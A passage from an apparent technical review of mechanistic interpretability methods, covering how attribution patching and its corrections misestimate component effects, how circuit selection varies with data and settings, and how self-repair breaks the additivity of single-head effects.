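The first involves attention. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to, producing one logit per key. The softmax function then converts these logits into weights that add up to 1. When only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends, where researchers call the attention saturated.

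Suppose a patch lowers a key's logit from 6 to −2. The key's weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so a linear estimate over the drop of 8 gives a change of −0.02. This estimate has the right sign for this weight but is about 45 times too small. Now suppose that each change in weight changes the output by the same amount, and that the same key also raises the output by 0.10 through its weight at another position. The estimated total is then +0.08, while the exact total is −0.78.

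Kramár and colleagues found evidence of this problem in the open model Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country a city is in. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed an attention weight. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key and linearise only the rest of the network. In the example, the estimate would then use the true change of −0.88, which preserves the sign. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

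The other situation is when a component's indirect effect through later layers nearly cancels its direct effect on the output. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is +0.10. An approximation that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of +0.01, which makes the component look unimportant. A 15% overstatement, which would hardly matter for either path alone, gives a total with the wrong sign, −0.035.

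Kramár and colleagues address cancellation with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. This breaks up cancellations that depend on the blocked layer. Of the three neurons whose ranks GradDrop corrected most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect if their direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect paths.

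However, GradDrop averages the absolute values of its estimates, so the full method, AtP*, finds important components but doesn't give the direction of their effects. Kramár and colleagues tested how well AtP* ranks components, but not how accurately it estimates the sizes of their effects. AtP* also ranked components noticeably worse when they measured the exact effects by denoising instead of noising, and they couldn't explain why.

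The reliability score is of limited use for estimates near zero, because dividing by a tiny estimate gives a huge score whether or not the sign is right. For these estimates, Zhang and Wang recommend looking at the absolute size of the error. If the possible error is larger than the estimate, the estimate can't be used to determine the true sign.

### Adding the second-order term

Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion can make the estimate far worse if that term uses only the curvature at the component itself. This local curvature is easy to calculate. A neuron in one of the model's feed-forward (MLP) layers takes an input z and outputs f(z), where f is a known function, so its curvature is given by f″(z). Zhang and Wang compared this with the curvature of the whole network's response in three model families. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were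 almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on f″(z) produced errors above 750%, much larger than the errors without correction.

They conclude that most of the error comes from the later layers' response to the patch. This is plausible for attention heads, but their evidence on neurons is less clear. By the chain rule, the effect of a neuron's own curvature on the output is scaled by the slope of the output with respect to f(z). The local formula they tested leaves out this slope, which could explain part of the mismatch. Their other measurements also suggest that f matters. The exact effect is the same whether one patches a neuron's input or its output, and only f separates the two, but in Pythia-2.8B attribution patching had a median error of 35% for inputs and 6% for outputs.

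The researcher can compute the full second-order term without building the whole matrix ∇²M, which would take a lot of compute. One backward pass gives the gradient ∇M, and a second differentiates the dot product of ∇M and δ to give the vector (∇²M)δ, known as a Hessian-vector product. The correction is half the dot product of this vector and δ. For M(a) = a − a² and d = 1.5, the correction is −2.25, which changes the estimate from 1.5 to the exact −0.75.

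When the curvature changes during the patch, the correction can overshoot. If we reverse the attention example, so that the logit rises from −2 to 6, the slope at −2 predicts a change in weight of 0.84, close to the exact 0.88. But the curve bends upwards at −2 and flattens later, and the second-order term extrapolates the initial bend over the whole distance. This adds 2.56, so the corrected estimate is 3.40, almost four times the exact change. The reliability score is about 3 even though the original estimate was good.

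Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each. In the attention example, four steps give 0.92, within 5% of the exact change. In general, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², while the computation grows in proportion to K.

Zhang and Wang report that correcting every component's score takes about 2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching alone. They describe achieving this speed by computing one Hessian-vector product for all components together and reading off each component's part. The part for component i is

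δᵢᵀ Σⱼ (∇²M)ᵢⱼ δⱼ,

which includes its interactions with every other component j. Patching component i alone involves no such interactions, so the sum can differ from the required term in size and even in sign. Zhang and colleagues measured how large the interactions can be in Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba. The root of the sum of a head's squared interactions was typically 6 times its own curvature in a set of 32 heads and 77 times in the full set of 1,152. Avoiding the interactions requires a separate product for each component.

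### Errors before and after correction

Zhang and Wang tested their corrections on models from five families, from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B. In the first task, the model had to choose the right name, as in the example of John and Mary, and they corrupted the prompt by swapping the names. In the second, it completed sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and in the third, it completed factual statements. For these two tasks, they corrupted the prompt by replacing one token with a random one. In all three, M was the log-probability of the correct next token.

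For each combination of model and task, they took the five components with the largest exact effects, averaged the absolute errors of their scores, and divided the average by the range of the exact effects. An error of 20% means the scores were off, on average, by a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest exact effects.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
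|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Years | GPT-2 Small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Years | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| Years | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
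| Years | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The errors depend more on the task than on the size of the model. On the names task, they are similar in GPT-2 Small and in Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than 60 times larger. On the facts task, the average error is around half the range, which is enough to reverse the sign of a fairly large effect.

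The one-step correction lowered the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was names in Pythia-410M, where it more than doubled the error because the patches were too long for a single expansion. Using five steps brought that error below the original 22%.

Zhang and Wang's theory accounts well for the errors on names but leaves most of the error on facts unexplained. If the errors on facts came from smooth curvature along the patch, going from one step to five should reduce the bound on the remaining error 25-fold. In Pythia-410M, the error fell only from 65.6% to 64.4%. Either the output changes too abruptly for a few steps to approximate well, or much of the error comes from something other than curvature along the patch.

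These figures describe the components with the largest effects. Across all the attention heads tested in a separate set of experiments, the median relative error was only 4% to 7% in four models. It was about 33% to 35% for the inputs of neurons and 42% to 45% for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

Zhang and Wang give absolute errors in their tables and don't report how often a score had the wrong sign. However, a relative error below 100% rules out a reversal, so the medians show that at least half of the scores for heads had the right sign. The medians are low, which suggests that the true share was much higher.

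The "sign-aware refinement" in an appendix gives a tighter bound on the error in the sum of many components' scores, but it doesn't show whether any individual component's sign is right. The second-order terms may be positive for some components and negative for others, so the errors partly cancel in the sum. In Gemma-2-2B, the uncorrected terms added up to only 20% of the sum of their absolute values, compared with 64% in Pythia-410M.

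Zhang and Wang's most detailed example is L4H11, a head in GPT-2 Small that detects repeated words. On the task with names, it had the seventh-largest exact effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, which was 4.4 times too small, and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

The reliability score of L4H11 was 1.32, above the level at which a sign can flip. If the three figures are signed, the error has the same direction as the estimate, so the estimate had the right sign. But Zhang and Wang rank heads by absolute scores averaged over prompts, and if these figures are averages of that kind, they don't show the head's sign. The example also shows that the remainder can matter a lot, since the correction added 0.230 and still left an error of 0.361.

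### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with attribution patching, flagging those with a high reliability score, and correcting only the flagged ones. They tested the flag on 3,600 scores for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting a score as bad if its relative error was above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the scores. It caught 89% of the bad ones (recall), but only 36% of the flagged scores were bad (precision).

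These rates imply that about 16% of all the scores were bad, compared with 3% of those that passed. The flag is therefore more useful for identifying good scores than bad ones. Some of its false alarms also result from the choice of thresholds. A score with a 40% error should be flagged under the 0.3 threshold, but it doesn't count as bad under the 50% threshold.

A threshold of 0.3 is stricter than necessary for a claim about sign. If there is no remainder, every sign is right up to a reliability score of 1, and above 1 only those with an opposing second-order term are wrong. The flag separated good scores from bad ones almost perfectly, except among components with the shortest patches or the smallest effects. The signs of small effects are also the easiest to reverse.

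The share of scores that a given threshold flags can also vary from one set of components to another. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged only 7% of scores, and correcting these lowered the median error by 10%.

Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged components of GPT-2 Small, with a threshold of 0.1, achieved 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the computation. But the reliability score already contains the second-order term, so a researcher who has calculated the score for every component can add the term to every estimate with no extra computation. Flagging saves computation only if the next stage is more computationally demanding, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

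When only a few signs are in doubt, exact patching is usually better than correcting the estimates with Hessian-vector products. An exact patch takes one forward pass, whereas a separate Hessian-vector product takes a forward pass and two backward passes and still leaves some error. On Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches run in batches.

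### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, applied to a patch instead of an image, computes the average of g′(t) from t = 0 to t = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals g(1) − g(0), the exact effect. For M(a) = a − a² and d = 1.5, the slope of M falls steadily from 1 to −2, so its average is −0.5. Multiplying by 1.5 gives the exact effect, −0.75.

In practice, the researcher samples the slope at a limited number of points. With ten points, integrated gradients performed about as well as the five-step correction for the same compute. Zhang and Wang found no significant difference in seven of nine comparisons, and the five-step correction did better in the other two. They also report that on names in Pythia-410M, the five-step correction had an error of 18.0%, compared with 18.5% for integrated gradients with 35 points, and used less than a third of the compute. But integrated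 gradients with ten points had an error of 17.3% there, so the comparison with 35 points doesn't show an advantage. The larger error with more points is also odd, since integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as points are added.

Integrated gradients is slow when applied to one component at a time. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so using ten points per head requires 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take 25 days of GPU time per task. Patching every head exactly would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt, and they needed those exact effects anyway to measure the errors.

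A faster version moves all components from their old activations to their new ones together, so ten points require only ten passes in total. But this changes what the method measures, because each component's slope now depends on how far the others have moved. Suppose M = 4ab − a, and a and b both go from 0 to 1. Patching a alone, with b still at 0, lowers the output by 1. Along the joint path, the slope with respect to a rises from −1 to 3 and averages 1, so the score is +1. Both numbers are correct, but a researcher who reads the joint score as the effect of patching a alone will get the sign wrong.

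### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass. It multiplies the change in activation by a propagation coefficient instead of the gradient. The coefficients come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that distributes a network's output backwards among its parts according to fixed rules. Several of these rules treat a troublesome part of the calculation as constant. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

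One rule concerns layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size before a layer uses them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite Nanda's early warning that this rescaling makes attribution patching unreliable for the residual stream. Their rule holds the scaling factor constant, as Nanda had also proposed. Kramár and colleagues analysed this change in a model that only rescales. It improved the estimate when the old and new activations had the same length or very different directions, but often made it worse when the activations were close together.

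Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about names in eight models. Relevance patching improved on attribution patching most for the outputs of MLP layers. There, its correlation with the exact effects was 0.99 in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.20 for attribution patching, and 0.96 in GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.01. For the residual stream, relevance patching did better in every model. For attention outputs, the differences were mostly small, and attribution patching was slightly ahead in GPT-2 Small, 0.98 to 0.96. In the largest model, Qwen2-7B, relevance patching reached only 0.55 to 0.62.

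Despite these correlations, relevance patching can get the sign wrong where attribution patching gets it right. Attribution patching becomes exact as the patch shrinks, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. Relevance patching doesn't have this guarantee, because its coefficients aren't slopes.

Neurons in GPT-2, for example, use the activation function GELU, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The relevance rule treats Φ(x) as a constant. At x = −1, this gives a coefficient of 0.159, while the true slope is −0.083, because GELU falls slightly before it rises.

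| Patch to the neuron's input | Exact change in its output | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.9 | −0.007 | −0.008 | +0.016 |
| −1 to 0 | +0.159 | −0.083 | +0.159 |

Relevance patching gets the sign wrong for the short patch, and attribution patching gets it wrong for the long one. The advantage of relevance patching in the experiments therefore applies to patches like those the researchers tested and may not carry over to smaller changes.

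### Measuring a few errors to correct the rest

Zhang and colleagues compared several remedies on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer. Most methods corrected or patched 256 neurons per layer and left the others with their original scores. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute exact effects. These are the results for the task with names.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
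|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the highest-scoring neurons | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| AtP* followed by exact patches | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| One-step correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Pilot sample and exact patches | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exactly patching all 14,336. Several methods have similar errors because most of the remaining error comes from neurons they didn't correct.

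Zhang and colleagues devised the method with a pilot sample. It patches a representative sample of 64 neurons exactly, takes the median error of their scores, and shifts every unmeasured score by that amount. It then uses the rest of its budget to patch the highest-scoring neurons. The shift helps because errors on the same prompt often have the same sign. In about half of the cases Zhang and colleagues examined in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer did.

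An error shared by every score in a layer flips signs in only one direction. If every score is 0.02 too low, components with exact effects between 0 and 0.02 appear negative, while components with negative effects keep the right sign. Adding 0.02 to every score would correct them all. This shift can be estimated from a representative sample of components, but when Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the highest-scoring neurons instead, applying it increased the error in eight of nine settings.

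Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured some heads' errors on 50 factual prompts and used them to correct the average scores on 100 new ones. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models. On the task with names, however, the same procedure increased it by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. They had again chosen which heads to measure by the size of their scores, and they suspect that the errors on those prompts were unrepresentative.

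## From component scores to circuits

Researchers often use component scores to select a circuit, the small part of a model that they believe carries out a behaviour. A circuit usually consists of edges, which connect one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. Attribution patching scores an edge by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient with respect to the receiving component's input. Researchers then average each edge's scores over many inputs, rank the edges, and keep those above a threshold.

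### Variation across inputs

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on one input at a time, for the tasks with names and years. The standard deviation of an edge's effects across inputs was often about half their mean. The standard deviation of its attribution patching scores was often larger than their mean.

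The approximate scores generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means had shrunk even more, so they varied more relative to their means. For example, an edge might have exact effects with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and attribution scores with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Saturated attention could produce this pattern, because it shrinks the scores on some inputs and not on others.

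If the effects follow a normal distribution with a mean μ above zero and a standard deviation σ, the effect is negative on a share Φ(−μ/σ) of inputs, so the ratio σ/μ determines how often the sign changes from input to input. The average over n independent inputs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so it is negative with probability Φ(−√n μ/σ).

| Standard deviation ÷ mean | Inputs with the opposite sign | Chance that an average over 10 inputs has the wrong sign | Chance for 100 inputs |
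|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08% | below 0.001% |
| 2 | 31% | 6% | below 0.001% |
| 5 | 42% | 26% | 2% |

An edge with a ratio of 1 therefore has the opposite sign on about one input in six, but the sign of its average over ten inputs is almost certain. The second column depends on the assumption that effects are normally distributed. For example, an edge with an effect of 1 on a fifth of inputs and 0 on the rest has a ratio of 2, but its effect is never negative.

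The last two columns leave out the recurring approximation errors that Zhang and colleagues measured, which averaging doesn't remove.

When a generally helpful edge gets a negative score on some input, the score may be wrong, or the edge may really work against the right answer there. Only an exact patch on the same input can settle which, but the ratios give a minimum for how often the scores have the wrong sign. If an edge's exact effects have a ratio of 0.5 and its attribution scores a ratio of 1, about 2% of the effects and 16% of the scores are negative. Even if every negative effect also has a negative score, the scores have the wrong sign on about 14% of inputs.

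The sign of an average score can also change from one sample of the data to another. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored edges on ten samples of the same data, using a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients. The average was positive in some samples and negative in others for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 Small on the names task, and for 6.5% in Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice questions. These edges have averages close to zero compared with their spread, but some may have large effects with opposite signs on different inputs.

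To remove these edges, Nikankin and colleagues use bootstrapping, which creates new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement. They keep an edge if a 95% interval for its average lies entirely on one side of a threshold. However, they divide the standard deviation across the bootstrap datasets by the square root of the number of datasets. That standard deviation is already an estimate of the average's uncertainty, so with ten datasets the interval is about three times too narrow. If the threshold is zero, they can keep an edge whose average is only 0.6 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence about its sign.

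### Overlap between circuits

A threshold can turn small changes in scores into different circuits. If the threshold is 0.100, an edge that scores 0.101 on one dataset and 0.099 on another is in the first circuit but not the second.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination of model and task and selected a circuit from each dataset. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. The mean index over eight combinations was 0.561. Two 20-edge circuits with that index would share about 14 edges.

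The scores behind this mean range from 0.33 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on years to 1.00 for GPT-2 Small on matching verbs to singular or plural nouns. The 1.00 is less impressive because the circuit this method finds for the verb task has only one edge.

Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped more, with a mean index of 0.790, as did those from paraphrased prompts, with a mean of 0.799. For the five combinations that had all three tests, the means calculated from the published figures are 0.43 for bootstrapping, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The low bootstrap mean is odd, since bootstrapping is meant to imitate the variation between new datasets of the same size. The tests may have differed in some other way, such as the amount of data. In Llama-3.2-1B on the names task, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for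 circuits from new datasets.

Changing the method's settings sometimes had an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "median circuit" for each task. On the years task, one configuration had an index of 0.086. It took the median over inputs rather than the sum, and replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt rather than with their mean. On the names task, a configuration that averaged the gradients from the two ends of the patch had an index of 0.071.

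These circuits were very small. The sizes and indices imply that the two circuits for years had 10 and 28 edges and shared 3, and that those for names had 9 and 6 edges and shared 1. Even if the larger circuit for years had contained every edge of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. All seven circuits for names disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so the comparison is mostly between circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour.

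The circuits agree more in GPT-2 Small. Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on the task with years and obtained 330 circuits, which together contained only 464 different edges. Random selection would have included thousands. But only four edges in their published ranking appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, so the method narrows the search a great deal without identifying a single circuit.

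Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the selection on at least 100 bootstrap datasets and report the mean Jaccard index and the variation in how well the circuits reproduce the model. They tentatively suggest an index above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. At that threshold, two circuits of 20 edges share about 18. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, test others, and vary the strength of the corruption.

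They acknowledge that they measured exact effects only in GPT-2 Small and on only two tasks, and that their circuits all came from attribution patching and its variants. They also note that the Jaccard index gives every edge equal weight, so it can be low even when the most important edges are always present. The instability is consistent with several different circuits explaining the behaviour equally well, but it could also come from small samples or approximation error.

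A circuit can include the same edge every time with the same wrong sign, so a high index isn't evidence that the signs are right. It also doesn't show that the circuit is specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across inputs, but removing them hurt performance on other tasks as much as on their own. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across inputs.

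### Signed and absolute selection

A sign error has no effect when researchers rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, but if they rank by signed score, it can move one of the most helpful edges to the bottom.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use both rankings. They test a circuit by corrupting every edge outside it and measuring the logit difference. If m(C) is the result for the circuit, m(N) the result for the full model and m(∅) the result with every edge corrupted, then

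faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit favors the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does, and a value above 1 means that the circuit favors it more strongly. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits of increasing size and summarize the results with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. They use signed ranking for CPR and absolute ranking for CMD.

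Suppose a model has four edges with additive effects of +4, −3, +2 and +1. The full model then has a logit difference of 4.

| Edges kept | By signed score | Faithfulness | By absolute score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 1 | +4 | 1 |
| 2 | +4, +2 | 1.5 | +4, −3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | +4, +2, +1 | 1.75 | +4, −3, +2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | all | 1 | all | 1 |

When we average over the four sizes to approximate the area, signed ranking has the better CPR (1.31 to 0.75) and absolute ranking has the better CMD (0.25 to 0.31). The signed circuits perform the task better than the full model because they leave out the edge that lowers its performance. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which signed selection gives better-performing circuits but discards components that matter because of their negative effect.

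Ranking by absolute score can make small circuits look very poor. If the edge with the largest absolute score is negative, the smallest circuit has negative faithfulness. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports negative values for small circuits and suggests this as the likely cause. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because a method that correctly identifies a strong negative component gets a worse result for including it.

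The example supports the objection. Replacing the −3 edge with the +1 edge in the two-edge circuit gives a faithfulness of 1.25 and halves the CMD, even though the new circuit leaves out the second most important edge. A low CMD can therefore come from leaving out positive and negative effects that cancel.

The benchmark's results for the task with names show how much the two metrics can disagree. The figures are from Mueller and colleagues and from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark.

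| Model | Edge scores | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Exact patching | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Small | Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 Small | With integrated gradients | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 Small | Random | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Exact patching | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Attribution patching | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | With integrated gradients | 1.63 | 0.02 |
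| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Random | 0.28 | 0.72 |

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, attribution patching is far better than random scores on CMD but no better on CPR. Wrong signs would explain this, because they spoil the signed ranking used for CPR but not the absolute ranking used for CMD. But the benchmark doesn't compare individual signs with exact effects, so this is a guess.

Exact patching does worse than integrated gradients in the same model, although its scores have no approximation error. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few inputs because exact patching is slow. They also point out that it measures each edge separately, so its scores may not predict the effect of corrupting many edges together.

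Nikankin and colleagues propose a compromise between the two rankings, filling a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and choosing the rest by absolute value. On the validation data, this improved CMD in three of six combinations of model and task and worsened it in the other three. In GPT-2 Small on the task with names, CMD fell from 0.041 to 0.022.

Their bootstrap filter for unstable signs improved CPR in all six combinations but worsened CMD in four, including a rise from 0.03 to 0.28 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the names task. Some of the discarded edges evidently affect the model's behaviour, even if the sign of their average effect is uncertain.

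### Heads that suppress the right answer

The best-known negative components are in GPT-2 Small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for the task with names. Three of them, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call these negative name movers and speculate that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

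*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied L10H7 on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. The paper attributes 76.9% of the head's effect to this mechanism, which lowers the model's overall loss.

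On the names task, the right answer is a word that has already appeared, so the same mechanism works against it. L10H7's negative score there is correct, and so is a positive score for its effect on web text. A researcher who concluded from the names task that the head makes the model worse in general would be applying the negative sign to inputs where it doesn't hold.

Leaving such heads out can make a circuit look more faithful. The 26-head circuit has a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the negative name movers or the backup heads, which take over when the name movers are missing. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. The omission became clear only when they removed further heads from both the circuit and the model, because the model then performed much better than the circuit.

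### Removing several heads together

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Because of it, the exact effects of single heads can be a misleading guide to the effect of removing several together.

In an invented model, a name mover head adds 3 to the logit difference. A backup head adds 1.5 if the name mover is absent and nothing otherwise. A negative head subtracts a third of the other two heads' total.

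| Heads removed | Logit difference | Change | Sum of single-head changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Name mover | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Backup head | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative head | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Name mover and backup head | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Name mover and negative head | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Each single-head change is exact, but the changes add up to zero, even though removing all three heads together eliminates the behaviour. The backup head's individual effect is exactly zero, so no threshold on individual effects would select it. In Zhang and Wang's expansion, patching components jointly adds terms for each pair, which no single-component score includes.

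*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured the discrepancy in GPT-2 Small, where the logit difference on the paper's prompts was 2.57. Removing the three name movers together lowered it by 0.28. Removing them along with their eight backups lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven single-head effects, 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the sum of the single-head effects roughly matched the joint effect. The underestimate is therefore specific to heads that can replace each other, which are also the heads a researcher studying the behaviour is most likely to group together.

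Both mechanisms in the invented model have counterparts in GPT-2 Small. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that the effect of one backup head, L10H2, rose from +0.05 to +0.31 when the name movers were removed. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on the names task, because they have less to suppress when nothing copies "Mary". The effects of the negative heads also depend on other parts of the circuit. The effect of L10H7 shrank from −1.25 to −0.62 without L8H6, which helps direct the name movers to the right name.

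*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that, for some heads in the names task, the opposition already exists in the intact model. It therefore disputes that these heads react to damage, as the term "self-repair" can suggest. The negative head in the invented example also opposes the name mover in the intact model, since it follows the same rule whether or not the name mover is present. Under either explanation, single effects do not add up.

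Self-repair also occurs outside the names task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models on ordinary text. They compared the change in the right word's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the head's own contribution to that logit. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. The compensation was usually partial and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so removing a head that supported the right word raised that word's logit.

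Layer normalisation alone can cause such a reversal. Removing a head often makes the residual stream shorter, and the final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything the other components have written. If r is the old divisor over the new one, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.2 to 0, and r is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.204, so the logit rises by about 0.1. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The size of the rescaling depends on how the researcher removes the head. When they replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with its output from other text, r was above 1 on 91% of the words where the head mattered most. When they set the output to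 zero instead, r was above 1 on all of those words.

Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things in each of four models and repeated the search on the remaining edges. It found no circuit with meaningful faithfulness in any model. The search would have missed a backup spread over many edges, but the result suggests that the redundancy in the names task isn't universal.

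Wang and colleagues propose completeness as a stricter test of their circuit. For every subset K of the circuit's heads, removing K from the circuit should leave about the same logit difference as removing K from the full model. A circuit that omits a backup fails when K contains the heads that the backup can replace. With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. The circuit passed for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But when they built subsets one head at a time to maximize the gap between the two logit differences, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. This search covered only a fraction of the subsets, so the largest gap may be even larger.

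## Influence scores compared with actual retraining

Training examples can substitute for one another, much as backup heads can. If a fine-tuning set contains fifty near-copies of a bad-advice dialogue, removing one may hardly change the model, but removing all fifty may change it a lot. Influence functions score the group by adding up the individual scores, so they can underestimate the effect of removing all fifty.

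For large models, researchers have to simplify the curvature matrix before inverting it, which adds errors of its own. If we assume for now that they can invert it exactly, how well do the scores predict the result of retraining?

### Groups of examples in logistic regression

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested group scores on logistic regression, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an input's features and converts it into a probability. They trained it with regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, which gives the training loss a single minimum. Retraining on the same data therefore always produces the same model, so the effects measured by retraining contain no noise.

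The researchers used five datasets, on subjects from spam to hospital readmissions. For each dataset, they built about 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They wanted to make the scores as inaccurate as possible, so they didn't pick most of the groups at random. Some groups contained examples with similar features or gradients, and others contained examples that all pushed the loss on one test example in the same direction. The researchers then retrained the model once for each group, leaving that group out.

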